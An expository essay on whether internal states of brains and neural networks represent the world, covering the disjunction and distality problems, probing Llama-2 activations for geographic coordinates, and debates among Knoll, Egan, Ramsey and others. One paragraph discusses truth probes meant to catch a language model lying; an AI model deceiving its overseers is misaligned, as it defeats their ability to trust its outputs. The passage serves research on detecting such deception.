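# When a neural network's internal states represent the world: criteria, tests and the role of cognitive integration

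## Internal states, contents and the gap between input and world

In cognitive science, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Psychologists and neuroscientists posit such states to explain how an animal finds its way home or how a person recognises a face. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now do the same, reporting that a network's internal activity represents the position of the pieces on a game board, the location of a city, or the truth of a sentence. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by finding the mechanisms inside it.

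In machine learning, "representation" often means no more than an internal encoding of data that a model can compute with. Every layer of every network has representations in that sense. Philosophers also require that the state be about something, and that an account of representation explain what makes it about that thing and not another. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the engineering usage but object when researchers move from it to claims about how models capture reality without explaining what determines the states' content.

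### Content, correctness and vehicle

The content of a state is what the state represents. Philosophers usually make this precise through correctness conditions. In *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, Knoll (2015) adopts John Collins's formula, on which a state has the content *x* only if there are conditions under which *x* is satisfied and conditions under which it is not. Someone who mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night is in a state with the content *cow*, which is incorrect because the animal is a horse. The satisfying conditions need never occur. Thoughts about unicorns have correctness conditions, as did chemists' thoughts about phlogiston, although neither unicorns nor phlogiston exist.

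Content can be wrong, which separates it from a weaker relation that people also call "meaning". Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire in this weaker sense, but if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this "natural" meaning with the meaning of sentences and thoughts, which can be false.

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content. The printed word "cow" is a vehicle made of ink, and its content is an animal. In a brain, the vehicle may be the firing of a group of cells; in a network, it may be a pattern of activity across many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that interpretability researchers often blur this distinction, using "feature" sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes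 for a thing such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding a vehicle and establishing its content are separate tasks, and researchers can mistake success at the first for success at the second.

### The snake and the retina

A monkey on a path sees a snake and leaps aside. Light reflected off the snake forms a pattern on the monkey's retina, signals travel up the optic nerve, and a group of cells in the brain starts firing. This firing, *S*, might be about the snake. Its content would then be distal, because it concerns a thing beyond the immediate input. *S* might instead be about the reflected light or the pattern on the retina. Those contents would be proximal, because they concern the input itself.

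The difference shows when the thing on the path is a coil of rope, which in poor light produces much the same retinal pattern. *S* occurs and the monkey leaps. If *S* means *snake here*, *S* is incorrect and the monkey has made a mistake about the path. If *S* means *this pattern on the retina*, *S* is correct and the leap needs another explanation.

Most theorists want visual states to have distal content, meaning that they represent objects in the world. According to Balthazar, visual experiences generally represent the colour, shape and size of objects, not the state of the incoming light or the retina. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists, as one constraint on any theory of representation, that it allow for distal content. Its example is V4, a visual area of the brain whose activity many neuroscientists take to represent the colours of objects. A theory on which V4 represents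 activity in V1, an earlier stage of visual processing, would violate the constraint. Developing a theory that meets this constraint has proved difficult.

### Why causes alone do not fix content

The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever causes it. Snakes cause *S*, so *S* means *snake*. But coils of rope also cause *S*, so by the same rule *S* means *snake or coil of rope*, and *S* is correct when the monkey leaps away from a rope. If a garden hose or an electrode in the brain caused *S*, *S* would mean that too. The state can never be false, because everything that causes it becomes part of what it means. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1980s. A theory that makes all misrepresentation impossible is mistaken, although Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, allow that a theory might show that a few kinds of belief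 are never false.

Statistical theories of content seem to allow for error. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state carries information about a condition only if, given the background circumstances, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, explain why few people now accept this as an account of content. Such certainty is rare in nature, and where it exists, error is impossible again, since the state occurs only when the condition holds. Later theories have a weaker requirement, that a state represents the thing with which it has the strongest statistical connection, which allows for occasional mistakes.

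The view that a state represents whatever it is most strongly connected with leaves no room for frequent errors. Artiga and Sebastián take the case of a predator that avoids bees, in a place where harmless droneflies have evolved to look like bees. Suppose each insect triggers the predator's avoidance state with probability 0.6, and 60 per cent of the insects are droneflies. Three alarms in five are then false, and the state is more strongly connected with droneflies than with bees. Yet if the state meant *dronefly*, the predator's refusal to eat a harmless meal would make no sense. A possible reply is that the state means only *bee-looking thing*, which covers both insects. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this is hard to extend to people, who can plainly think about bees as such even where most of the insects they call bees are droneflies. The reply also moves the content back towards appearances,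 and so towards the input.

That retreat leads to a separate difficulty, the distality problem. *Snake* and *rope* are rival causes at the same stage of the chain that ends in *S*. The snake and the retinal pattern are different stages of one chain, and the nearer stage always has a statistical advantage. Once the retinal pattern is given, learning that a snake is present does nothing to change the probability of *S*:

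$$P(S \mid \text{pattern and snake}) = P(S \mid \text{pattern})$$

Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none can handle both. So even a high correlation between an internal state and a fact about the world does not determine the state's content. Most theorists add another factor, commonly the function that the state acquired through evolution or learning.

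### Inside a language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. To do this, it turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers computed while the model processes a particular text are called its activations.

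In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer reads the list at its position, draws in information from earlier positions through an operation called attention, and adds its result to what was there:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + f(h, \text{earlier positions})$$

The running total *h* is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, later layers can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

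During the main phase of training, engineers run the model over very large amounts of text and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Each adjustment reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. This score measures only how well the model predicts text and has no term for cities, board positions or facts.

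Researchers study a network's internal states mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from the activations. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change the activations or weights to see what changes downstream.

### Four candidate contents for one pattern

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that the coordinates of places could be predicted from the activations of Llama-2 models using probes. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with Llama-2-7B. He gave the model place names one at a time, took the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. On places left out of its training, the probe reached an R² of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

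Take the pattern that arises when such a model has just read "Lisbon". At least four things could be its content.

| Candidate | What the pattern would mean | When it would be incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The prompt has just contained the name "Lisbon" | The pattern occurs without the name in the prompt |
| Word co-occurrence | This name turns up near words such as "Portuguese" and "Atlantic" | The name does not turn up near those words |
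| What writers believe | People who write about Lisbon take it to be on the Portuguese coast | They take it to be somewhere else |
| How things are | Lisbon is on the Portuguese coast | Lisbon is somewhere else |

For a well-known city, the pattern is correct under all four readings, so accuracy on well-known cities cannot decide between them. Suppose instead that an old atlas placed a small island 300 kilometres too far east and every later writer copied the error. A model learns from their texts, and a probe on its activations returns the wrong position. The pattern is incorrect if it is about the island's location, but correct if it is about what writers believe. To separate belief from wording, suppose that the writers know the island's true position but a tourist board pays them to describe it as if it lay in warmer waters. The words around the name then no longer match the writers'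 beliefs. A prompt that describes the island without naming it can separate the token reading from the rest.

The token reading is the proximal one, and the distality problem is especially serious for language models. Light from a snake can vary while the snake stays still, but the tokens and weights fully determine a language model's activations. The same prompt produces the same pattern whatever has since happened in Lisbon. Still, if the activations only recorded the name, we would not expect them to group Lisbon with other Portuguese towns. Barenholtz found that a probe on the embedding of a name's last token, before any layer had processed it, reached an R² of only 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Most of the probe's remaining accuracy came from processing in context.

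Co-occurrence is a more serious rival. It can be defined exactly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for instance, counts pairs of nouns within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia and gives a pair at distance *d* the weight 16/*d*. Such counts contain a surprising amount of geographical information. Barenholtz replaced the model's activations with static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers summarising which words each word appears near, and still obtained an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates. Part of the signal was spelling. Names of eastern places sat closer to British forms such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places closer to "ucla" and "purdue". With embeddings for particular Wikipedia entries, which separate places of the same name, the figure rose to 0.79. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.9 on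 the same places, and its typical error was 758 kilometres against 2,448. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) mathematically links the statistics of text to the map-like layouts that models learn, with a proof for word-embedding models.

Barenholtz claims that a successful probe cannot distinguish a representation of place from associations between words. He does not conclude that language models lack models of the world. Equally, a pattern that can be predicted from word statistics need not be about those statistics, just as *S* need not be about the retina. Word statistics carry geographical information because geography shaped what people wrote.

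The possibility that a model's internal states represent what writers believe matters most for research on truth. Several groups have found that probes can use a model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones, and one paper's title says that a model's internal state "knows" when the model is lying. Developers hope to catch deception by comparing such states with the model's outputs. But on familiar topics, true sentences are mostly ones that writers accept, so a probe that detects accepted sentences would do just as well as one that detects true sentences. It would fail where common opinion is wrong. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also objected that the early probes generalised poorly and that nobody had shown that the model used the information the probes detected.

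### Having a content and needing one

It is easy to confuse what a state is about with whether an explanation has to mention that content. People say that water seeks its own level and that lightning wants to get to ground, but physicists can explain both without seeking or wanting. In his dissertation, Knoll asks when talk of content in cognitive science is a similar figure of speech and when it explains something that nothing else can. His rule, which he calls Pylyshyn's Razor after the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, is to leave content out of an explanation if removing it takes away no explanatory power.

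A state can have content even when that content does not help to explain a particular process. Knoll suggests that a state in the visual system might have content that helps to explain how a person recognises objects but adds nothing to an account of how the state takes part in processing fine and coarse patterns of light. The state would have its content in both cases. So explaining a model's output entirely by which activations feed into which others does not show that the activations lack content, and proving that a pattern is about Lisbon does not by itself improve the explanation of the output. But Knoll also thinks that if no good explanation ever needed a state's content, one should conclude that it had none. Some theorists go further and attribute content only once someone has shown that it is useful.

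To assess whether a network represents the world, it makes sense to ask first whether explaining what it does requires attributing content to its internal states, because a purely computational explanation may be enough. If content is needed, the investigator must then show that it is distal, meaning that it concerns the world beyond the input. For a language model, there is the further question of whether training on text could give its states contents about anything beyond text. The next step is to examine whether the particular network's later processing uses the state, and whether the state is cognitively integrated, meaning that many parts of the system can use it and many kinds of evidence can revise it. On Knoll's account, an explanation needs content because the state is open to revision by many kinds of evidence, so evidence about integration can give the investigator reason to revisit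 the first question.

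## Deciding whether an explanation needs content at all

Pylyshyn's Razor, named by the philosopher Michael Devitt, is the principle that explanations should leave out content by default, provided that no generalisation is lost. Knoll compares content with quintessence, the fifth element of earlier physics. Physicists can now drop quintessence without losing any generalisation, and this is clear even without a complete theory of explanation. Some cases in cognitive science will be harder, because dropping content may make a theory simpler in one respect and clumsier in another. Knoll sets these aside and argues only that many cases are clear.

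The rule concerns generalisations because any single movement of an animal, or any single output of a language model, has a physical explanation that doesn't mention content. If having such an explanation were enough to make content unnecessary, we would never need content to explain anything, including why people go to the shops. Content might be needed to explain a pattern that holds across many episodes or many individuals.

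### Three steps for typing a state

To generalise, an investigator has to count states that occur at different times, or in different individuals, as states of the same type. Knoll's argument yields a procedure for doing this:

1. Try to type the states by their proximal causes, meaning the stimuli at the system's surface that produce them.
2. If that fails, try to type them by computational role, meaning the inputs, other states and outputs to which they are causally connected.
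3. Add content only if there is still a generalisation that neither description captures.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can find its way around a U-shaped barrier to reach sugar, and the chemicals touching its membrane explain the route without any state that represents places. The mould is a single cell with no nervous system. Small units in its membrane vibrate faster when they touch food, and slower when they touch salt or the cell's own slime trail or are exposed to light. The cell flows towards the fastest vibration, so it avoids places it has already visited. Biologists who studied this behaviour credited the mould with a spatial "memory", but they put the word in quotation marks.

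Knoll's example of a case that seems to need the third step comes from Pylyshyn in 1980. Mary runs out of a burning building. She might have smelled smoke, heard an alarm or taken a phone call from a neighbour. These stimuli have no physical property in common, but each leads her to believe that the building is on fire, and this belief explains why she runs in all three cases. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that Mary's belief must have some internal vehicle, *F*, and that we could say *F* makes her run. Fodor answered that there may be no single *F*, because different internal states might carry the belief on different occasions and share nothing except what they are about.

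Knoll treats this as an empirical question, to be settled case by case. Stich is right that an explanation can omit the supposed content if a single computational type corresponds to it, but otherwise omitting the content loses the generalisation. The same question arises for a language model. Its tokens and weights determine every activation, but the prompts that produce a given activation pattern might have no describable feature in common as strings of tokens, and the pattern might not have a constant role in later layers. The third step would apply only in that case.

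### Whether computation already requires content

The second step assumes that one can describe a computation without saying what its states are about. Fodor denied this. His 1975 slogan was "No computation without representation", and he later defined computations as causal relations among symbols that reliably respect the symbols' meanings. Computers attracted him as a model of thought because a machine can respect meanings in this way, passing from true premises to a true conclusion, while responding only to the shapes of the symbols. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, accordingly held that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. His critics objected that if the processes respond only to form, it is hard to see what the content contributes.

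Fodor also worried that the claim that minds compute could be trivial. If a system computes whenever its physical states can be mapped onto the steps of a program, then even a rock computes, because with enough ingenuity one can find such a mapping for it.

Knoll's answer begins with two adding machines. Given the numerals 1 and 2, the first prints 3, and given 2 and 3, it prints 5. The second works in binary, so it prints 11 when given 1 and 10, and 101 when given 10 and 11. If we replace every numeral in the first machine's table with its binary counterpart, we get the second machine's table. This match is enough to class the two as performing the same computation, without mentioning numbers. Michael Rescorla, a philosopher who defends the role of content in computational explanation, points out that the second table is not addition if we read it in base ten, since ten and eleven do not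 make one hundred and one. Knoll accepts that theorists sometimes want to distinguish computations by meaning, but denies that they always have to.

A mapping onto the rock may exist, but it doesn't help explain anything the rock does. Mappings onto brains do help, and Knoll readily adds that mappings onto ant colonies might too. This gives up the hope that computation sets minds apart from everything else. But Fodor feared that the claim would be empty, and it isn't, because it is true of brains and ant colonies and has no explanatory use for rocks.

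### The desert ant

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* leaves its nest on a winding search for food. When it finds some, it walks back in a straight line instead of retracing its path. The usual explanation is path integration, a running total of the ant's own movements. One group of internal states changes with the number of steps, and because the steps are of roughly equal length, these states correlate with distance. Another group changes with the polarisation of the light that reaches the ant (the direction in which the light waves vibrate), and correlates with heading. The ant's nervous system combines them in a way that corresponds to adding arrows end to end. If stretch *i* of the outward walk covers *d* steps at heading *θ*, the homing vector is

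$$\mathbf{h} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

An ant that has walked 40 steps east and then 30 steps north should therefore walk 50 steps in a straight line, ending 40 steps west and 30 steps south of where it turned back.

Knoll, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, thinks we can explain how the ant gets home without saying that it knows where its nest is. An investigator can classify the ant's internal states by what produces them, such as a certain number of leg movements and a certain change in the light, and can then predict the walk home from any outward route. Knoll imagines turning the ant on its back, moving its legs back and forth and stimulating its light detectors in the right order. If the account is correct, the ant should then set off on a straight course that the experimenter has calculated in advance. Nobody had tried this when he wrote. He adds that we could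 assign the states any content, even content about unicorns, without changing the prediction, because the ant gets home by using states that correlate with distance and direction.

Experiments on displaced ants seem to support him. When experimenters carry an ant from the food it has found to a place with no food, the ant starts the same homeward walk it would have started from the food. The step count and the light already predict the direction and length of this walk, so saying that the ant has a false belief about where it is adds nothing. The navigation seems to be an encapsulated process, which only a fixed and narrow set of inputs can influence.

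The result could also mean that the ant can revise its course but never gets evidence that it has been moved, since ants know nothing about experimenters. Knoll replies that ants are clearly sensitive to food, since they stop searching when they find it, yet its sudden absence makes no difference to their walk home. This reply is rather weak, because it concerns only one kind of evidence, and an ant that has finished foraging may have no use for evidence about food. Knoll also describes his ant as an idealisation. Newer studies suggest that real desert ants navigate in more complicated ways, and he leaves open whether explaining their navigation would require content.

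Extra senses alone would not mean that the explanation needs content. If hairs on the ant's body responded to gravity, the ant could correct for hills, and the investigator would have one more input to list. Content becomes a serious option only when there seems to be no way to list the inputs.

### Stored snapshots and a car with a home button

Suppose the ant could also walk straight to its nest after experimenters anaesthetised it and left it at a random spot in its home territory. One day it wakes east of a rock, facing north, and another day it wakes west of the rock, facing south. The two views produce quite different patterns on its retina. The ant now seems to be responding to the rock itself and to where the nest lies relative to the rock.

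Knoll describes a mechanism that would produce this behaviour without any state about the rock. Every half second during its earlier walks, the ant stores the current pattern on its retina together with the motor instructions that would take it home from that spot. When it wakes, it wanders until the pattern on its retina matches a stored one, then carries out the instructions stored with it. Something similar seems to happen in fruit flies. In a 1993 experiment, researchers tethered flies in a flight simulator and heated them whenever they faced certain visual patterns. The flies learned to turn away from these patterns, but did so only when a pattern fell on the same part of the retina as during training. When the researchers moved it a few degrees up or down, the flies no longer reacted.

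Two ants might each store a thousand snapshots of a rock and have none in common. A defender of content can argue that what unites the snapshots is that they are all of the rock. Knoll replies by imagining one ant in virtual-reality goggles. At the spot where the other ant stores a view of the rock, this ant stores whatever the goggles show. When it returns to that spot and the goggles show the same thing, it also walks home. A generalisation about states that represent the rock would leave this ant out. Both ants' stored states are paired with instructions that lead home from the place where the ant stored them. That is a computational role, so the procedure ends at the second step.

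The verdict would change if the ant could revise its course using touch, the colour of the sand and an open-ended range of other evidence. Honeybees may come close, since they can fly home from places they seem never to have visited.

The ant may not need a representation of space to act on its desires. It could walk north-west because it wants to be at home, without believing that home lies to the north-west. Knoll illustrates this with a person in a self-driving car that navigates exactly as the ant does, by counting wheel rotations and registering polarised light. The car takes her on a random drive through salt flats until she sees a flamingo. Then she presses a button marked "Home" and it drives her back. She has thoughts about flamingos and home, but neither she nor the car needs any state about where home is.

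Treating the pair as a single reasoner would also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the passenger decides she would rather go back to some alpacas she saw earlier. The car cannot take her there because it can return only to its starting point, but someone who credited her and the car with beliefs about the terrain would expect them to reach the alpacas. Knoll admits that the example does not refute a philosopher who holds that a state capable of satisfying a desire to get home thereby has content about where home is. Even so, that content would not help to explain how the car gets home.

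### Water tubes that estimate the light

Models of perception often use the vocabulary of reasoning, which makes content look harder to avoid. One example is colour constancy, our ability to see a surface as having the same colour under different lights. A white sheet in red light can send the eye the same wavelengths as a red sheet in white light, so the visual system has to separate the surface from the illumination. David Brainard and colleagues modelled this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

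$$P(\text{light} \mid \text{cones}) = \frac{P(\text{cones} \mid \text{light}) \times P(\text{light})}{P(\text{cones})}$$

Here "cones" stands for the response of the colour-sensitive cells in the retina. The first term in the numerator is the likelihood, the probability of that response under a given light. The second is the prior, how common that light is. Brainard's group based the priors on measurements that other researchers had made outside a window at Stanford, every minute from dawn to dusk over 20 days.

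Psychologists call these quantities hypotheses, and a hypothesis is always about something. Knoll replaces them with amounts of water in a row of tubes, one for each possible light. When light strikes the retina, the cones' response causes water to flow into each tube in proportion to the likelihood. Each tube then leaks until only a fraction equal to the prior remains.

| Light | Water pumped in (likelihood) | Fraction kept (prior) | Water left |
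|---|---|---|---|
| 400 nm | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 500 nm | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

(The dissertation mistakenly gives the last figure as 0.0125.) The tube for white light ends up fullest, and the system settles on white. Bayes' theorem also divides each product by the same number, which does not change their order.

The tubes perform the whole calculation. To explain how, we need to know what fills each tube, how fast it leaks, and that the leaks happen to match how common each light is outdoors. Knoll argues that on any physical implementation of the model, the states can be classified by what causes them and how they interact. This is a stronger claim than that the model could run on physical parts, which is true of any model. Burge agrees with Knoll about the ant but thinks constancies do require content.

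Knoll contrasts the tubes with a satellite analyst who uses the same formula to work out the colour of an object on the ground. The analyst might start by assuming white light, then read the Stanford measurements and adjust his priors, then adjust them again because the site has red soil and constant cloud. Almost anything he learns could be relevant. Knoll calls this openness isotropic revision and thinks it is why an explanation of the analyst needs content.

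### Rescorla's objection

The visual system can change its priors as well. Most people's vision works as if light came from above, which affects whether a shaded patch looks like a bump or a dent. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst found that this assumption shifts when people repeatedly touch objects whose shape conflicts with how they look. Nico Orlandi, who also defends a content-free account of early vision, had suggested that the system simply rewires itself. Rescorla objected that this does not explain why a particular history of stimulation makes the system rewire itself in one way rather than another, or at all. If the prior is a state that represents light as probably coming from above, the change is easy to explain. The experience was evidence that light comes from elsewhere, so the system lowered the probability that it comes from above.

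Knoll replies by adding a spring to each tube to control its leak. The stiffer the spring, the less water escapes. After each estimate, the remaining water drains out over the spring and makes it stiffer. In a room with constant red light, the tube for red keeps ending up fuller than those for green and blue, so its spring gets stiffer and it leaks less the next time. The prior for red light has risen in response to red light, although nothing in the apparatus represents how common red light is.

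He calls this a just-so story and does not claim that it fits the experiment. In the experiment the correction came from touch, while the springs respond only to the output of the tubes. Adding an input from touch might fix this mismatch. Knoll allows a process to have more inputs, as long as the investigator can list them, and gives the example of a likelihood that varies with the width of the pupil. But someone would have to build and test such a model.

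In Charles Yang's model of language learning, a child begins with many candidate grammars and tries one on each sentence. The grammar's weight goes up if it can analyse the sentence and down if it can't. Children who hear Dutch come to favour Dutch-like grammars, although no state records how common Dutch is. Knoll leaves open whether the model still needs states that represent grammars or sentences. He also accepts that Rescorla's criticism of Orlandi may stand until somebody produces a comparable model of vision.

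The exchange therefore does not settle whether explaining the visual system requires content, but it shows that we can explain how a process adapts to the statistics of its surroundings without appealing to content. Training adapts a neural network's weights to the statistics of its data, and if Knoll's argument is right, this alone is no reason to attribute content to the network's states.

### Other tests of when content is needed

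Fodor proposed a test in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) to separate creatures with minds from simple organisms that merely react. He suggested that an organism needs representational states if it responds to "nonnomic" properties, which do not figure in any law of nature. Being a crumpled shirt is such a property, since physics has laws about light and mass but none about crumpled shirts.

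This test has a weakness that the three-step procedure is meant to avoid. A person presumably recognises a crumpled shirt from its edges, folds and shading, which do fall under laws. If so, one could explain the response by citing them, without mentioning the shirt. To insist that the person is responding to the shirt itself, one would already have to know that a representation of the shirt belongs in the explanation, which is what the test was supposed to establish. One can answer Knoll's question, whether anyone can list the inputs that matter, without first deciding what the organism is responding to.

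Pylyshyn held that whether explaining a process requires content depends on whether the process is cognitively penetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals can alter it in ways that make sense given those beliefs and goals. The Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that some of vision is not penetrable, because two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, still look unequal after you have measured them. Pylyshyn thought that early vision embodies certain assumptions about the world without representing them, and that talk of knowledge and inference is useful only where a principle such as rationality unifies the generalisations. Fodor had taken nearly the opposite view in 1983, when he described encapsulated perceptual systems as drawing inferences about the world.

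Knoll thinks Pylyshyn asserted this more than he argued for it, and much of the dissertation supplies the missing argument. The two tests usually agree, but not always. Most of what a person believes might have no influence on a specialised system that can still use an indefinite range of evidence within its own field. Knoll thinks the system for processing speech sounds is like this, so explaining it requires content.

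The philosopher William Ramsey's "job description challenge", from 2007, requires anyone who attributes content to a structure to explain how having content is relevant to what the structure does. Many uses of the word "representation" would fail this challenge. Tonneau reports Ramsey's finding that the word covers several notions in cognitive science, and that some have more in common with behaviourism, the older attempt to explain behaviour through stimuli and responses, than cognitive scientists may admit. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, lists a related requirement of Ramsey's, that a theory should not turn representations into mere causal relays.

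Ramsey thinks that models and maps can meet the challenge. He imagines Bob, who wants to know who Alice's brother-in-law is. Bob sits in a room with marks he cannot read and rules for manipulating them by shape. The marks happen to be arranged like Alice's family tree, and by following the rules Bob produces the mark for Jim, the right answer. According to Ramsey, we cannot understand why Bob succeeds unless we treat the marks as standing for people. Knoll replies that it is enough to know that there is a structural correspondence, meaning that relations among the marks mirror relations among the people. Once we have stated that, he sees nothing left for content to explain.

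Ramsey could answer that to represent something is to use a structure because it matches that thing. Knoll can accept this as a theory of where content comes from, but he would still ask what we gain by calling the match "content". Much of their disagreement is about whether explaining behavior by a match and its use is an alternative to explaining it by content or one way of doing so. Researchers studying a network that contains something like a map will find that the choice affects how they report the finding more than what they look for.

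Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, agree with Ramsey that the vehicle's job matters. They argue that theories that base content on information and biological function count too many things as representations unless they also specify how the system uses the vehicle. They think neuroscientists do find states with the right kind of use, but that plants have representations in this sense too, so meeting Ramsey's challenge is not enough to show that a state is distinctively mental.

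### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, goes further than Knoll in one respect. She accepts that computational models posit real internal vehicles, but excludes claims about what they represent in the world from the theory itself. On her account, the theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and which internal states vary with which features of the normal environment. This is enough to explain why the organism succeeds and why it sometimes fails. She calls statements about what the states represent an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability researchers set out to explain, such as seeing or grasping.

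Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates this with a model of reaching. To move a hand to a cup, the brain computes the difference between two positions:

$$X_{\text{target}} - X_{\text{hand}} = X_{\text{difference}}$$

A sailor who knew the distance and direction from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure could find his course by the same subtraction. The mathematical description is the same for the brain and the sailor, and "hand" and "treasure" belong to the gloss. Egan does keep one kind of content in the theory proper, since the mechanism's inputs and outputs represent the numbers or vectors that the function relates. Knoll's treatment of the two adding machines suggests that one could do without even this content.

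A gloss can still be useful. Egan points out that it helps researchers follow the flow of information through a system and can serve as a placeholder for an unfinished theory. The vision scientist David Marr labelled one structure EDGE before there was an account of the processing that would justify the name. An interpretability researcher who labels a direction in a network "latitude" before finding out what later layers do with it may be doing much the same.

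Egan and Knoll would probably agree about many of Egan's examples, because they come from early vision and motor control. They would disagree about Mary and the satellite analyst. Egan claims that the theory proper can fully explain how an organism deals with its environment. If no computational type unites the many states that make Mary run, Knoll would say that such a theory explains each escape but not what the escapes have in common.

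Egan also holds that the researcher's purpose helps determine which content is the right one to assign to a state. Someone who studies the frog's place in its habitat may say that a state in its visual system represents flies, while someone who studies how the visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Knoll, by contrast, takes no position on what gives a state its content. If a theory based on natural selection implied that the ant's states represent the distance to the nest, he could accept it and still leave distance out of his explanation of the walk home. He also does not claim to have found the only explanatory use for content, so an investigator who stops at the second step may still find another explanation that needs it.

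## Choosing between content about the input and content about the world

If the three steps show that an explanation needs content, the investigator still has to work out what that content is. This brings back the distality problem of why *S*, the state in the monkey's brain, should be about the snake and not about the light or the retinal pattern, which usually correlate better with *S*.

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates the distality problem from a dispute about properties. Some cells in a toad's brain fire when a worm crawls past. Researchers may agree that the firing is about the worm but disagree about whether it represents the worm as food, as a worm or only as something small, long and moving. The distality problem comes before this dispute, because we need a reason to think that the firing is about the worm at all, and not about the toad's retina.

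### The strongest statistical connection

Around 2000, Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith each put forward a version of the view that the strongest statistical connection determines content. Artiga and Sebastián set out Usher's version as two conditions. A state *S* represents a condition *C* if

$$P(S \mid C) > P(S \mid C') \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid S) > P(C \mid S')$$

for every other condition *C′* and every other state *S′*. The first inequality selects the condition that makes *S* most likely. The second compares *S* with other internal states. If some cells respond to dogs and others to mammals in general, dogs might be the best trigger for both groups, but a dog is more likely to be present when the dog cells fire, so only they represent dogs. The proposal resembles what many neuroscientists do when they identify what a cell in early vision represents by finding the stimulus that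 makes it fire most strongly.

A small example shows where the proposal leads. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about one thing we remove by learning another. If two yes-or-no variables are each "yes" half the time and disagree with probability *e*, they share

$$I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. Suppose a snake is on the path on half of the monkey's walks. A cue, such as a coiled shape on the retina, usually occurs when a snake is there and not otherwise, but it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If *S* simply copies this cue, *S* and the cue never disagree and share 1 bit. *S* and the snake disagree one time in ten and share only 0.53.

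Suppose the monkey now has three cues, a shape, a hiss and a smell, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. *S* occurs when at least two cues are present. It is wrong about the snake only when at least two cues are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. It differs from any given cue 9 per cent of the time.

| Information shared with *S* | One cue | Three cues, majority vote |
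|---|---|---|
| The snake | 0.53 bits | 0.82 bits |
| Any single cue | 1 bit | 0.56 bits |
| All the cues jointly | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With three cues, *S* is more strongly related to the snake than to any single cue. But the cues jointly determine *S*, so *S* is still more strongly related to the condition *at least two of the cues are present*, which is a condition of the input. Usher's first inequality compares particular conditions instead of averages, but it gives the same order. The probability of *S* is 1 given at least two cues, 0.972 given a snake and 0.91 given a particular cue. Adding more cues would not put the snake ahead of every input condition, because the snake affects *S* only through the cues.

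Artiga and Sebastián find the same fault in accounts of the brain. The fusiform face area, a region of the visual system, responds strongly to faces, and neuroscientists usually take it to represent them. But faces affect it only through earlier neurons, including some in the thalamus, and its activity will normally depend more closely on those neurons than on the faces. The statistical proposal would therefore imply that the area represents those neurons rather than faces.

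Eliasmith tried to prevent this by excluding any candidate that an internal computation links to the state. Artiga and Sebastián object that many theorists define computations over representations, so we would have to know which states represent before we could apply the rule. This objection is much weaker if Knoll is right that we can specify a computation without content. Their other objections are harder to answer. The rule excludes neurons, but it doesn't exclude the light outside the eye or the property of looking like a face. It also wrongly excludes some candidates, since some brain states seem to represent other states of the brain or body.

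The philosopher Robert Rupert instead restricts the candidates to natural kinds, roughly the kinds recognised in successful sciences. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this fails whether or not photons and patterns of neural activity are natural kinds. If they are, the restriction leaves them as candidates alongside the face. If they are not, it wrongly implies that no state could ever represent them.

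### Several routes to one object

Dretske returned to the problem in 1986 and accepted that it has no solution for some organisms because they are too simple. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. Dretske saw no principled reason to say that such a bacterium's internal state is about north rather than something nearer, if the magnets are its only way of detecting north.

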